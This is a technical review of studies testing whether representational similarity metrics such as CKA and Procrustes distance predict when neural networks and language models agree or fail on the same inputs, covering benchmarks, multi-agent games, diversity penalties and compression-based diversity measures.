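To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues split the representation in BERT's last layer into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and deleted them starting with the lowest-variance ones. They counted how many they had to delete before each metric showed a larger change than it did between two random seeds. At each stage they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the representation, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With the full representation, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

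| Metric | Components deleted before the metric registered the change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, two models can be as similar by CKA as two copies of one design trained from different random seeds, even though a linear probe could extract far more information from one than from the other.

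Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a general test. From a set of representations, they took the most accurate one on some task as the reference and measured how far each of the others was from it. A good metric should give larger distances to representations with larger gaps in accuracy. The table shows some of the rank correlations between distance and accuracy gap.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
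|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Film reviews, with a probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed of BERT and number of deleted components | Film reviews, with a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for BERT's final training | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for all of a smaller BERT's training | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for all of a smaller BERT's training | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
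| Seed of an image classifier | Distorted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not computable |

The high correlations in the first row are the least surprising. The probe performs poorly on BERT's early layers and well on its later ones, so any metric that can distinguish early layers from later ones will show a high correlation.

The third row is more relevant to untested inputs. McCoy and colleagues had trained 100 copies of one BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores from ordinary sentences only, and the scores still correlated with accuracy on the misleading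 pairs. The representations therefore held some information about how the copies would handle unfamiliar inputs that accuracy on ordinary sentences did not provide, which supports examining models' internals.

However, the researchers needed the misleading sentences to identify the most accurate copy, which served as the reference. An assessor without such sentences would not know which copy to use. A gap in accuracy is also weak evidence of which inputs two models get wrong. Ding and colleagues point out that two inaccurate models may resemble the best model more than they resemble each other, because they make different mistakes.

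No metric was much use on the harder sets. For sentences with numbers, the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less between these models, or that varying the seeds for both stages of training made the differences harder to detect. An assessor could not tell from the scores alone whether a new case resembled the misleading sentences, where the metrics worked moderately well, or the sentences with numbers, where they did not.

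### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 similarity metrics, 14 network designs and seven datasets. The datasets cover text, images and graphs, which are networks of linked items such as research papers that cite each other. Two of *ReSi*'s six tests check the similarity scores against the models' predictions. One repeats the earlier comparison with differences in accuracy, and the other compares two models' outputs on each input. The second is more informative because equally accurate models can give different answers.

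For both tests, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They measured how often the two models in a pair chose different answers and how far apart their probabilities were. For the second measure they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The table shows how well some of the similarity metrics tracked this divergence in one example from each domain. A positive correlation means models with more similar representations also had more similar outputs.

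| Metric | Graphs | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Most of the correlations are positive but modest. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in the pairs' ranking. On text, the pairs that PWCCA rated as more similar tended to have more different outputs. The similarity scores tracked gaps in accuracy less well. For the same text models, the correlation was −0.06 with CKA and 0.17 with the Jaccard similarity.

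In the other four tests, the researchers know in advance which representations should be alike. Three use groups of models trained in different ways, and a metric passes if it rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. One of these three varies how many training labels are random, and another varies how much the training data has been altered to make models robust. The fourth test checks whether a metric rates neighbouring layers in a network as more similar than distant ones.

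The remaining test, on shortcuts, bears most directly on joint failure, because models that rely on the same shortcut are likely to fail together when it misleads them, like the two classifiers that recognised cows by the grass. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training data that could indicate the correct label. For one group of models the feature was always correct, for another it was random, and for the rest it was correct only part of the time. In the image example, CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and the Jaccard similarity all separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. On text, CKA scored only 0.38 and the Jaccard similarity 0.64. Guessing would score about 0.29 if there were three groups of five models.

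The perfect scores on images show that a metric can detect a shared weakness, but the researchers made this easier than it would be in practice. They compared the models on test inputs where the shortcut was set at random, so it often pointed to the wrong label. An assessor who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such inputs. If the shortcut and the real feature always occur together in the comparison inputs, a model that relies on the shortcut may look much the same as one that relies on the real feature.

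No metric did best across all tests and domains. In the overall ranking, CKA came first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity did best on images. A minor choice in preparing the data can also reverse a result. In the graph example, Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output when the researchers first divided each representation by its norm, and −0.18 when they did not.

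The assessor therefore has to choose a metric, and the only good way to find out which one works for a given kind of model is to measure behaviour as well. *ReSi* recommends metrics for each domain, but its prediction tests cover only the last layers of models that differ in their seeds, whereas someone assembling a diverse set would normally choose models with different designs, training data and developers.

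### Vision models with different designs

Two studies of more varied vision models report closer links between similarity and behaviour. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) studied more than 70 models, including image classifiers, models trained without labels, and models trained on images with text. The task was to pick the odd one out of three images. For each model, they found the two images with the most similar representations and counted the third as the model's choice. For each pair of models, they compared linear CKA with how often the two models made the same choice. Agreement rose with CKA for almost every pair. They call the correlation high but give no coefficient.

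This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers computed the choices from the models' representations rather than from their usual outputs, such as category labels. Linear CKA compares two models' tables of dot products between image representations, and the odd-one-out choices come from cosine similarities, which are dot products adjusted for length. Two models with nearly the same table will therefore tend to make the same choices almost by definition.

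The same study also shows that the choices depend heavily on how one computes them from the representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear transformation of each representation to reproduce people's choices. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model trained on images and text, this raised agreement with people on the task from 46.7% to 60.6%. The original representation already contained relevant information that its raw distances didn't reflect.

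*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight similarity metrics on 19 vision models and 20 sets of images. Some sets contained familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches, silhouettes and false-colour photographs. Others required new distinctions, such as between species of flower. The researchers trained a new linear readout on each model's representation, usually from the layer just before the output, and recorded its answers on held-out images. They compared these answers across models using nine measures of behaviour, including which categories the models confused and whether they were right on the same images. One of the nine was Cohen's kappa, the statistic behind error consistency.

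| Metric | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a linear combination of one model's units predicts each unit in the other. Neuroscientists often use it, but here it corresponded poorly to behaviour. The nine behavioural measures correlated with one another at 0.85 on average, so the results would probably be similar for error consistency alone.

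These are among the best results for internal metrics, but the set of models included some untrained ones with random weights. An untrained network differs greatly from a trained one in both its internal representations and its answers, so pairs that mix the two can produce a high correlation by themselves. Bo and colleagues report how well each metric separated pairs of trained models from mixed pairs. The gap averaged 3.73 standard deviations for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for CCA. The smallest gap among the behavioural measures was 1.68.

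As a rough calculation, suppose four of the 19 models were untrained, which gives 105 pairs of trained models and 60 mixed pairs, and suppose the metrics were unrelated to behaviour within each group. With the gaps above, Procrustes distance would still correlate with behaviour at about 0.55 across all 165 pairs, and CCA at about 0.17. The reported correlations are 0.70 and 0.22. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect how well each metric detects that a network has been trained, which doesn't help someone choose between two finished products.

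Differences in design had much less effect on behaviour. The behavioural measures separated convolutional networks from Transformers by at most 0.61 standard deviations on average, while soft matching, a metric that pairs up individual units, separated them by 1.61. A buyer who used soft matching to look for diversity could therefore choose two models with different architectures that make much the same mistakes. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study finer differences, such as those between seeds, and that another kind of readout could give different results.

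### Language models playing games together

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, examined whether similarity predicts how language models behave when they work together. They used 23 open-weight models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This gave 276 pairs, including 23 that paired a model with itself. For each pair, they computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages as inputs, and repeated the analysis with two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions.

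Each pair played four games that reward cooperation or coordination:

- In word guessing, one model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word from the hint and its first letter.
- In the public goods game, both models pay into a pot that grows by 30% and is then split equally.
- In divide-a-dollar, each model demands a share of a dollar, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than a dollar.
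- In the beauty contest, each model tries to name a number close to two-thirds of the pair's average.

Scores rose with similarity in every game. The table shows the estimated increase in score as CKA goes from 0 to 1, after adjusting for differences in how well the models play.

| Game | CKA measured on Wikipedia | CKA measured on the other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 88% | 58% to 63% |
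| Public goods | 35% | 30% to 33% |
| Divide-a-dollar | 30% | 14% to 16% |
| Beauty contest | 4.5% | 3.4% to 4.7% |

On the Wikipedia passages, the pairs' similarity scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. Correct guesses in the word game rose by about 66% from the least similar pairs to the most similar.

The other four games were creative tasks, such as writing a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree. The two models shared ideas, and then each wrote its own version. Potter and colleagues collected ten responses and counted how many were distinct. Pairs with higher similarity produced less variety in all four tasks. The effect was strongest for haiku, where the estimated number of distinct responses fell by 3.4 as CKA went from 0 to 1. Writing quality showed no clear trend.

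Similar models may cooperate better only because they make the same choices. Potter and colleagues tested this in the three games with numerical choices by controlling for the difference between the two models' numbers. CKA still predicted the scores in the public goods game and divide-a-dollar, but not in the beauty contest. The link between CKA and cooperation also remained after they controlled for differences in general ability. It remained in a separate analysis that controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, split text into tokens in the same way or differed in size. CKA was the strongest predictor in that analysis, but going from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by only 0.06 standard deviations, and those standard deviations may include differences between the games.

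Similarity in the first third of the layers had the strongest link with both cooperation and variety. Potter and colleagues suggest that the link depends on whether two models represent words and basic meanings in similar ways. That would make sense in a word-guessing game, but this similarity may be less relevant to mistakes in long calculations, which could arise in later layers.

The study supports using CKA to choose models for brainstorming, where low similarity was associated with more varied ideas and no loss of quality. It is less relevant to cross-checking because most of the games have no correct answer for both models to miss, and a pair that coordinates well could agree on either a right or a wrong answer.

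Low CKA can be misleading as evidence of diversity. The lowest score among the 23 models, 0.106, was between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. Most families had higher similarity between their own members, but the Gemma models scored low with most other models too.

Averaging over all pairs of layers may explain part of this, since a network whose layers differ greatly from one another gets a low average even when compared with itself. But the Gemma pair also had the lowest score, 0.288, when the researchers matched each layer with its most similar counterpart. Or a few extreme values may dominate the representations, as in Davari and colleagues' examples. Whatever the cause, the low score is not a good reason to think the two models make different mistakes, especially since Kim and colleagues found more shared wrong answers among models from the same developer.

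### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the range of models they compare. Correlations are high when a set includes untrained networks or layers at very different depths, because almost any reasonable metric can detect such large differences. They are lower, and sometimes close to zero, when the models differ only in their random seeds. Two finished products from different companies fall between these cases, since both are well trained but may differ in design, data and training method. None of these studies measures how closely similarity scores for such pairs track agreement between the models' answers.

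The measured link between similarity and agreement also depends on how behaviour is read out from the representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues derived behaviour from distances within the representation, and Bo and colleagues trained a new readout of the same kind for every model. Both methods remove the differences between the models' own readouts, so they are likely to make the link look stronger. *ReSi* used the models' actual outputs and found a weaker link.

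*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tested 17 language models, each with 20 sets of instructions. Models whose representations changed across more layers, as measured by CKA, had more varied outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A model's readout stays the same when its instructions change, so a change in its representations is more likely to affect its answers than a similar difference between two separate models.

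### Agreement and joint failure

Even a metric that tracked agreement perfectly could predict joint failure poorly, because accurate models agree mostly on questions that both answer correctly. The table compares three pairs of models on yes-or-no questions.

| Pair | Error rate of each model | Correlation between errors | Agreement | Both wrong | Second model wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
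| Weak, independent | 20% | 0 | 68% | 4% | 20% |
| Strong, independent | 5% | 0 | 90.5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Strong, correlated | 5% | 0.3 | 93.35% | 1.7% | 33.5% |

The weak pair agrees least but fails together most often, so someone who took low agreement as a sign of safety would choose the worst of the three pairs. The two strong pairs, from the earlier worked example, fail together at very different rates, but their agreement differs by less than three percentage points. A similarity metric could correlate very well with agreement across a varied set of models by separating weak pairs from strong ones, and still not distinguish the two strong pairs.

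Agreement is much more informative when accuracy is held constant. On yes-or-no questions, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

rate of joint failure = (first error rate + second error rate − rate of disagreement) / 2.

For the correlated pair, this is (5% + 5% − 6.65%) / 2, or about 1.7%. If every pair has the same error rates, ranking pairs by agreement also ranks them by joint failure. The text example in *ReSi* comes closest to this case, because its models differ only in their seeds and sort film reviews into two categories. CKA's correlation there was 0.48, but that figure concerns the models' probabilities, which can also differ on reviews that both models classify correctly.

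When there are more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives only a lower limit on joint failure. Researchers then have to examine the inputs the models get wrong. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) takes a step toward this by sorting problems according to how many of 14 language models solved them and comparing the models' CKA on easy and hard problems.

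## Whether models with similar representations fail on the same inputs

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang found that 14 language models had more similar representations on problems that most of them failed. The study compares groups of problems, so it doesn't show whether pairs of models with more similar representations are more likely to fail together, which is what someone choosing a second model needs to know.

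### Similarity on failed and solved problems

The 14 models come from eight families and have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Usama and Chang gave them 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded each model's representation of the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and averaged linear CKA over all 91 pairs of models. They grouped the problems by how many models solved them and then, for each pair of models, by how the two answered.

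| Problems compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Solved by 0 to 4 of the 14 models (201 problems) | 0.897 |
| Solved by 10 to 14 of the 14 models (224 problems) | 0.830 |
| Both models in the pair wrong | 0.959 |
| One right and one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both right | 0.897 |
| The two models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| The two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |

In 83 of the 91 pairs, CKA was higher on problems where the two models disagreed than where they agreed. SVCCA and nearest-neighbour overlap were also higher on hard problems than on easy ones. When the researchers extended the comparison to two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the gap was almost the same, with similarity of 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones.

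Huh and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest the opposite, since it attributes convergence to models' success in representing the world. Usama and Chang suggest that the cause is attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the representation of the current one. On hard problems, the models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt. Each representation is then closer to a plain blend of the input, and such blends are similar across models. In the six models they checked, the correlation between the spread of attention and the number of models that solved a problem was between −0.41 and −0.48. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and Usama and Chang acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause.

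The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas science questions can be answered correctly in many ways. They proposed this after seeing the result and say it needs separate testing.

Untrained models, whose weights are still random, had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained models, and their nearest-neighbour overlap was higher too (0.592 against 0.435). Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from the input and the shared Transformer design. An untrained model has learned nothing about science or mathematics, so this kind of similarity can't reflect shared misconceptions.

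### How far the results can be trusted

CKA is biased upwards when a layer has many effective dimensions relative to the number of inputs. These groups contain only about 200 problems each, while the layers are thousands of units wide. The bias is most obvious for the five problems that all 14 models solved, where CKA was 0.912. With five inputs, two unrelated layers with only 50 effective dimensions would score about 0.91.

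The bias is less able to explain the gap between hard and easy problems, because the two groups are almost the same size. Under the approximation for wide layers, cutting the easy group from 224 problems to 201 would raise its score from 0.830 to 0.847 at most, which leaves three-quarters of the gap. Four base models, which had no training in following instructions, provide stronger evidence. Their easy group was smaller (100 problems against 173), so the bias should have raised its score relative to the hard group's, but CKA was still 0.827 on the easy problems and 0.962 on the hard ones. (The paper reports this gap as 0.117, but the two figures differ by 0.135.) The bias could still matter if the representations of hard problems vary in more directions than those of easy ones. Null calibration within each group would show whether it does.

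Some of the gap may also arise because the hard and easy groups contain different proportions of each subject. Prompts from different benchmarks look different, and any obvious grouping of the inputs raises CKA. CKA was 0.067 higher on hard problems than on easy ones when all the subjects were pooled, but the average gap within single subjects was only 0.02. The gaps were 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 in mathematics. The figures for single subjects are less reliable, however, since splitting 200 problems into three groups leaves about 67 in each.

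The results for late layers are harder to interpret. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and they conclude that models take in a problem similarly but produce their answers differently. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. The two figures for later layers conflict if they describe the same part of the network, unless the two analyses matched layers differently. Both come from the last token of the prompt, so neither describes what happens while a model writes its answer.

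The overall score of 0.612 for trained models also has two possible explanations. It covers all 800 problems, so it should contain less upward bias than the scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for the smaller groups. But it is also close to the average of the scores for layers before and after the dividing point. The comparison with untrained models has a similar weakness, because random layers may have more effective dimensions and therefore more bias. The result for nearest-neighbour overlap, which width doesn't inflate, suggests that the difference between trained and untrained models is at least partly real.

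### How often the 14 models failed together

The average joint failure rate can be calculated from the study's published counts. If m models fail on a problem, m(m − 1)/2 of the 91 pairs fail on it together. Averaged over all pairs and the 800 problems, the rate is 28.8%. If the models failed independently, their separate error rates would give 24.1%. Average error consistency is therefore roughly 0.19, which is low for models whose CKA is between 0.83 and 0.90 on the same problems.

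Some of these failures may be due to badly formatted answers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got 51% of the problems right and the 1.5-billion-parameter version got 55%, which would be surprising if the score measured only knowledge and reasoning. If some models lost marks for formatting, their errors would look more independent than if a person had graded the answers.

The average doesn't show whether the more similar pairs shared more errors. The table gives two invented pairs whose average CKA matches the study's results.

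| Pair | CKA on hard problems | CKA on easy problems | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.87 | 25% |
| B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 32% |

Both pairs of models are more similar on hard problems than on easy ones, as in the study, but the less similar pair fails together more often. If every pair followed this pattern, higher similarity would predict fewer joint failures.

Usama and Chang advise against choosing models for an ensemble by their low CKA. They say low CKA is largely unrelated to the differences in errors that make ensembles work, and recommend comparing the models' outputs on problems of similar difficulty. The advice may well be right, but their results don't establish it, because they didn't compare each model pair's CKA with its shared errors. They could have, since they had a CKA score for each of the 91 pairs and a record of which problems each model solved.

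Another of their experiments tests the link between representations and errors more directly. They trained a linear probe on one model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to a second model. It predicted the second model's successes and failures with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models share a weak internal signal of which problems are hard. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test, so the shared signal may accompany errors without causing them.

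### Image classifiers that converge but still disagree

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Jones and colleagues had previously found that networks of different designs develop more similar internal representations as adversarial training makes them more robust. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet with four similarity metrics, but on two smaller image datasets, only nearest-neighbour similarity on ordinary images rose significantly with robustness.

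As robustness increased, two networks gave the same answer less often on ordinary images, even on ImageNet. The difference arose mainly in the readouts, and when the researchers retrained these on the existing representations, the networks agreed more. Mismatched readouts therefore also occur in networks trained with ordinary procedures.

Lower agreement does not necessarily mean fewer joint failures. Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images, and less accurate models can agree less often but fail together more often. The study shows that networks with similar representations can give different answers, but not that they fail independently.

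Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich also measured how similar two networks' representations were on images where the networks agreed and on images where they disagreed. Metrics that use the whole arrangement of the inputs, including CKA and Procrustes distance, gave higher similarity for the disagreements, while nearest-neighbour similarity was slightly lower. Sample size could explain this contrast if there were fewer disagreements than agreements, because smaller samples raise CKA and Procrustes similarity scores by chance. Either way, the global scores did not indicate which images the two networks would disagree on.

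### Training models to be different inside

All these studies compare models without changing them. A more direct test of whether representations affect shared errors is to change the representations and count those errors again.

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, trained one image classifier normally on CIFAR-10, then trained a second with a penalty for having representations that resembled the first's. At a chosen layer, a linear connector predicted the second network's activity from the first's, and the penalty was proportional to how accurate the predictions were. The connector kept learning throughout, so the second network couldn't avoid the penalty just by reordering or rotating its units.

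The method made middle layers almost completely dissimilar, as measured by CKA. Layers near the beginning and end were harder to change. The table shows the effect on the networks' answers, with ranges across four choices of layer.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency, two networks | 0.520 | 0.444 to 0.456 |
| Error consistency, five networks | 0.516 | 0.468 to 0.487 |
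| Accuracy of the second network | 94.7% | 94.3% to 94.6% |
| Accuracy of two networks combined | 95.4% | 95.5% to 95.7% |
| Accuracy of five networks combined | 95.9% | 96.0% to 96.1% |

Across all comparisons, error consistency fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the new networks were almost as accurate as before. With error rates of about 5.3%, the largest reduction lowers the share of images that both networks get wrong from about 2.9% to 2.5%. The second network is then wrong on about 48% of the images that the first gets wrong, down from 55%. If their errors were independent, it would be wrong on about 5% of them.

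This is the best evidence that internal similarity contributes to joint failure, and it suggests the contribution is small. Changing a middle layer almost completely removed only about a seventh of the excess joint failures. The rest may be due to the similarity that remained in early and late layers, or to the training images, which were the same for both networks. Also, the comparison networks were trained without a penalty, and a penalty unrelated to the first network might have changed the errors somewhat too, by disturbing training.

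Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, trained all the members of an ensemble together and pushed their representations apart. CKA measures the similarity between two networks' representations as the cosine of the angle between their Gram matrices. When that angle is small, changing it slightly hardly affects the cosine, so a penalty on CKA itself does little to separate nearly identical networks, where separation is most needed. The researchers therefore used a penalty that grows rapidly as the angle shrinks.

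For five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty barely changed the ensemble's accuracy, which was 96.2% with it and 96.3% without. The researchers then mixed in photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on. An ordinary ensemble was less certain about a random house number than about a random familiar image 96.2% of the time, compared with 96.7% with the penalty. This rose to 99.9% when the researchers also trained the networks to be different and uncertain on artificial images such as noise and grids. Because that version was trained directly to be uncertain, its improvement can't be attributed to internal diversity alone.

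These results measure the ensemble's accuracy and its ability to recognise unfamiliar images, not how often two members are wrong on the same familiar image. A network trained to classify only animals and vehicles will misclassify every house number, so all the members fail together on house numbers however diverse they are. Diversity still helps if their wrong answers differ, because the user can take the disagreement as a warning.

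### A penalty that language models got around

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) begins with an extreme case of shared failure. Each image in a dataset by Shah and colleagues has two halves, a handwritten digit and a vehicle. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image. Shah and colleagues found that every network they trained used only the digit. Changing the digit would therefore make them all fail together.

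Yunis trained a series of small networks and barred each from using the strongest directions in the weights of the earlier ones. The first networks were wrong almost every time the digit in an image was swapped, but swapping the vehicle had no effect. Later networks came to rely on the vehicle and were wrong more than 60% of the time when it was swapped, so an early and a late network would fail on different altered images. But the later networks were less accurate on ordinary images, and the method did not work on a larger image classifier. There, the barred networks were about as similar to one another by CKA as networks trained from different random starts, perhaps because they had relearned the same features in a different arrangement.

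Yunis therefore tried penalising CKA directly. For each batch of data, the method picked an earlier network at random and added the CKA between its middle layer and that of the network being trained to the training loss. Yunis trained an ensemble this way on ImageNet, then tested how well a linear probe on its combined representations could classify images from another dataset, CIFAR-100. The probe's accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 29.8% for an ensemble of ordinary networks. The penalised ensemble had therefore learned a wider range of features, though this does not show whether its members made different mistakes.

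The penalty did not help with language models. Yunis trained small models on simple stories and tested ensembles of them on Simple English Wikipedia. The average prediction loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it, and four variations on the method did no better. The penalty lowered CKA between the models' representations, but their outputs remained similar, as did their gradients, which indicate how training would adjust each representation to improve the next prediction.

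Theory had already shown that a network can change its representation and keep its outputs. In this experiment, ordinary training produced such a change when the penalty favored it. Penalties on the outputs did not help much either. When Yunis rewarded models for making different predictions, the loss stayed between 7.66 and 7.69. The task may be part of the difficulty, since models that must all predict the same text can differ only so much without getting worse.

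### Training methods and shared errors

An older approach changes how the models learn and leaves their representations to follow. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 image classifiers and compared others with a standard one, a ResNet-50. They grouped the other models by how their training differed from the standard model's:

1. only the random starting weights;
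2. settings such as the learning rate;
3. the architecture;
4. the training objective, for example learning without labels;
5. the training data, which was often much larger and collected in another way.

Most comparisons included only models with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, so that differences in ability would not affect the results. The share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly rose from each group to the next. At equal accuracy, a higher share means fewer joint failures.

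The standard model was 76.5% accurate, and ALIGN, which had learned from a different collection of images and text, was 75.5% accurate. Together they reached 83.4%. Even much weaker models could help if their training was different enough. CLIP-S, another model trained on images and text, was only 63.3% accurate, but adding it to a version of the standard model that was 76.2% accurate raised accuracy to 77.7%. CLIP-S was better than the standard model at recognising man-made objects but worse with nature.

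The more differently two models were trained, the more their representations differed, as did their errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined units from two models and counted how many a linear classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. It needed 2,304 units if the models differed only in their random start, 1,392 if they differed in architecture and 512 if they differed in training data. The classifier needed fewer units from models trained more differently because those units repeated less of the same information.

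So a change in training altered both the features and the errors. This supports looking for diversity in the training data, but it doesn't show that the features caused the difference in errors, or that among pairs whose training differed equally, those with less similar representations shared fewer errors. The advantage may also be harder to obtain with today's language models, because their developers use much of the same public text. Kim and colleagues found that all pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of those on HELM, gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

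### Predicting shared errors from compressed text

The closest anyone has come to predicting which language models will fail together used only the models' outputs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou tested whether the way two models write predicts if they will make the same mistakes on unrelated questions. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare the answers.

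A compression program shortens a text by replacing patterns that it has already met. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. For texts x and y with compressed sizes C(x) and C(y), the normalised compression distance is

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y),

where C(xy) is the compressed size of the two joined together. If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and both together to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. It is close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

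This distance also depends on how often each character occurs, which can reflect formatting habits. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and used the results to predict the original distances. Their measure of diversity was the part they could not predict, which depends on the order of the text. Pairs of models with a larger distance had slightly more shared errors before this correction and fewer after it.

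To measure shared errors, they asked the same 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. Among the cases where at least one of two models was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this figure for the two models' error rates and for how often other models' wrong answers to the same question matched.

Across the 703 pairs, more diverse models tended to share fewer errors. The partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), controlling for the two models' average accuracy, the gap between their accuracies, and the difference in meaning between their answers. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on two very difficult ones, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340). The average corrected score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the least diverse pairs to 0.086 among the most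 diverse. Difference in meaning by itself barely predicted shared errors, with a correlation of −0.019 after controlling for accuracy.

The correlation of −0.216 is small. It accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' ranking, so it would be a poor basis for choosing between two particular models. The interval reflects variation between benchmarks but not the choice of models, because the same 38 models were tested on all ten. When Tieman and Markou allowed for the choice of models, the interval excluded zero on only four benchmarks. They describe the evidence as observational and did not test whether choosing more diverse models improves a system. Their score also combines how often two models fail together with how often they then choose the same wrong answer, so it can't be used to tell which of the two the diversity measure predicts.

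Still, the study has features that the work on internal similarity lacks. It measures diversity on one set of prompts and errors on another, so a positive result is evidence about inputs outside the comparison set. It also compares pairs of models, controls for accuracy and adjusts for the shared errors expected by chance.

### Whether convergence implies correlated failure

Huh and colleagues argued that models' representations converge as the models improve, and other researchers found that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. Both trends could follow from capability, even if similar representations don't cause correlated errors. For example, if similarity and error correlation each correlate with capability at 0.6 and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and this correlation will disappear among models of equal capability.

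Shared training data is another possible common cause of similar representations and shared errors. Suppose two models learn from web pages that repeat the same false claim about a medicine, and these pages lead both models to represent medical text in similar ways and to repeat the claim. Training the second model on the same pages with a penalty on CKA would make its representations less similar to the first model's, but it would probably still repeat the claim.

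The experiments are consistent with similar representations having a weak effect on shared errors and a common cause having a stronger one. Changing the representations of image classifiers reduced their shared errors by about a seventh at most, and doing the same to small language models left their outputs nearly unchanged. Changing the training data and objective clearly changed the errors of image classifiers. These experiments used different models and measures, so they can't give a reliable ratio between the two effects.

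Convergence therefore doesn't imply correlated failure. Models can represent inputs similarly but answer differently because their readouts differ. They can also share errors on inputs that are hard for all of them, whether or not their representations are similar. The convergence that remained after calibration was mainly in which inputs the models represent as neighbours. Whether language models that are similar in this way also share more errors has to be tested separately.

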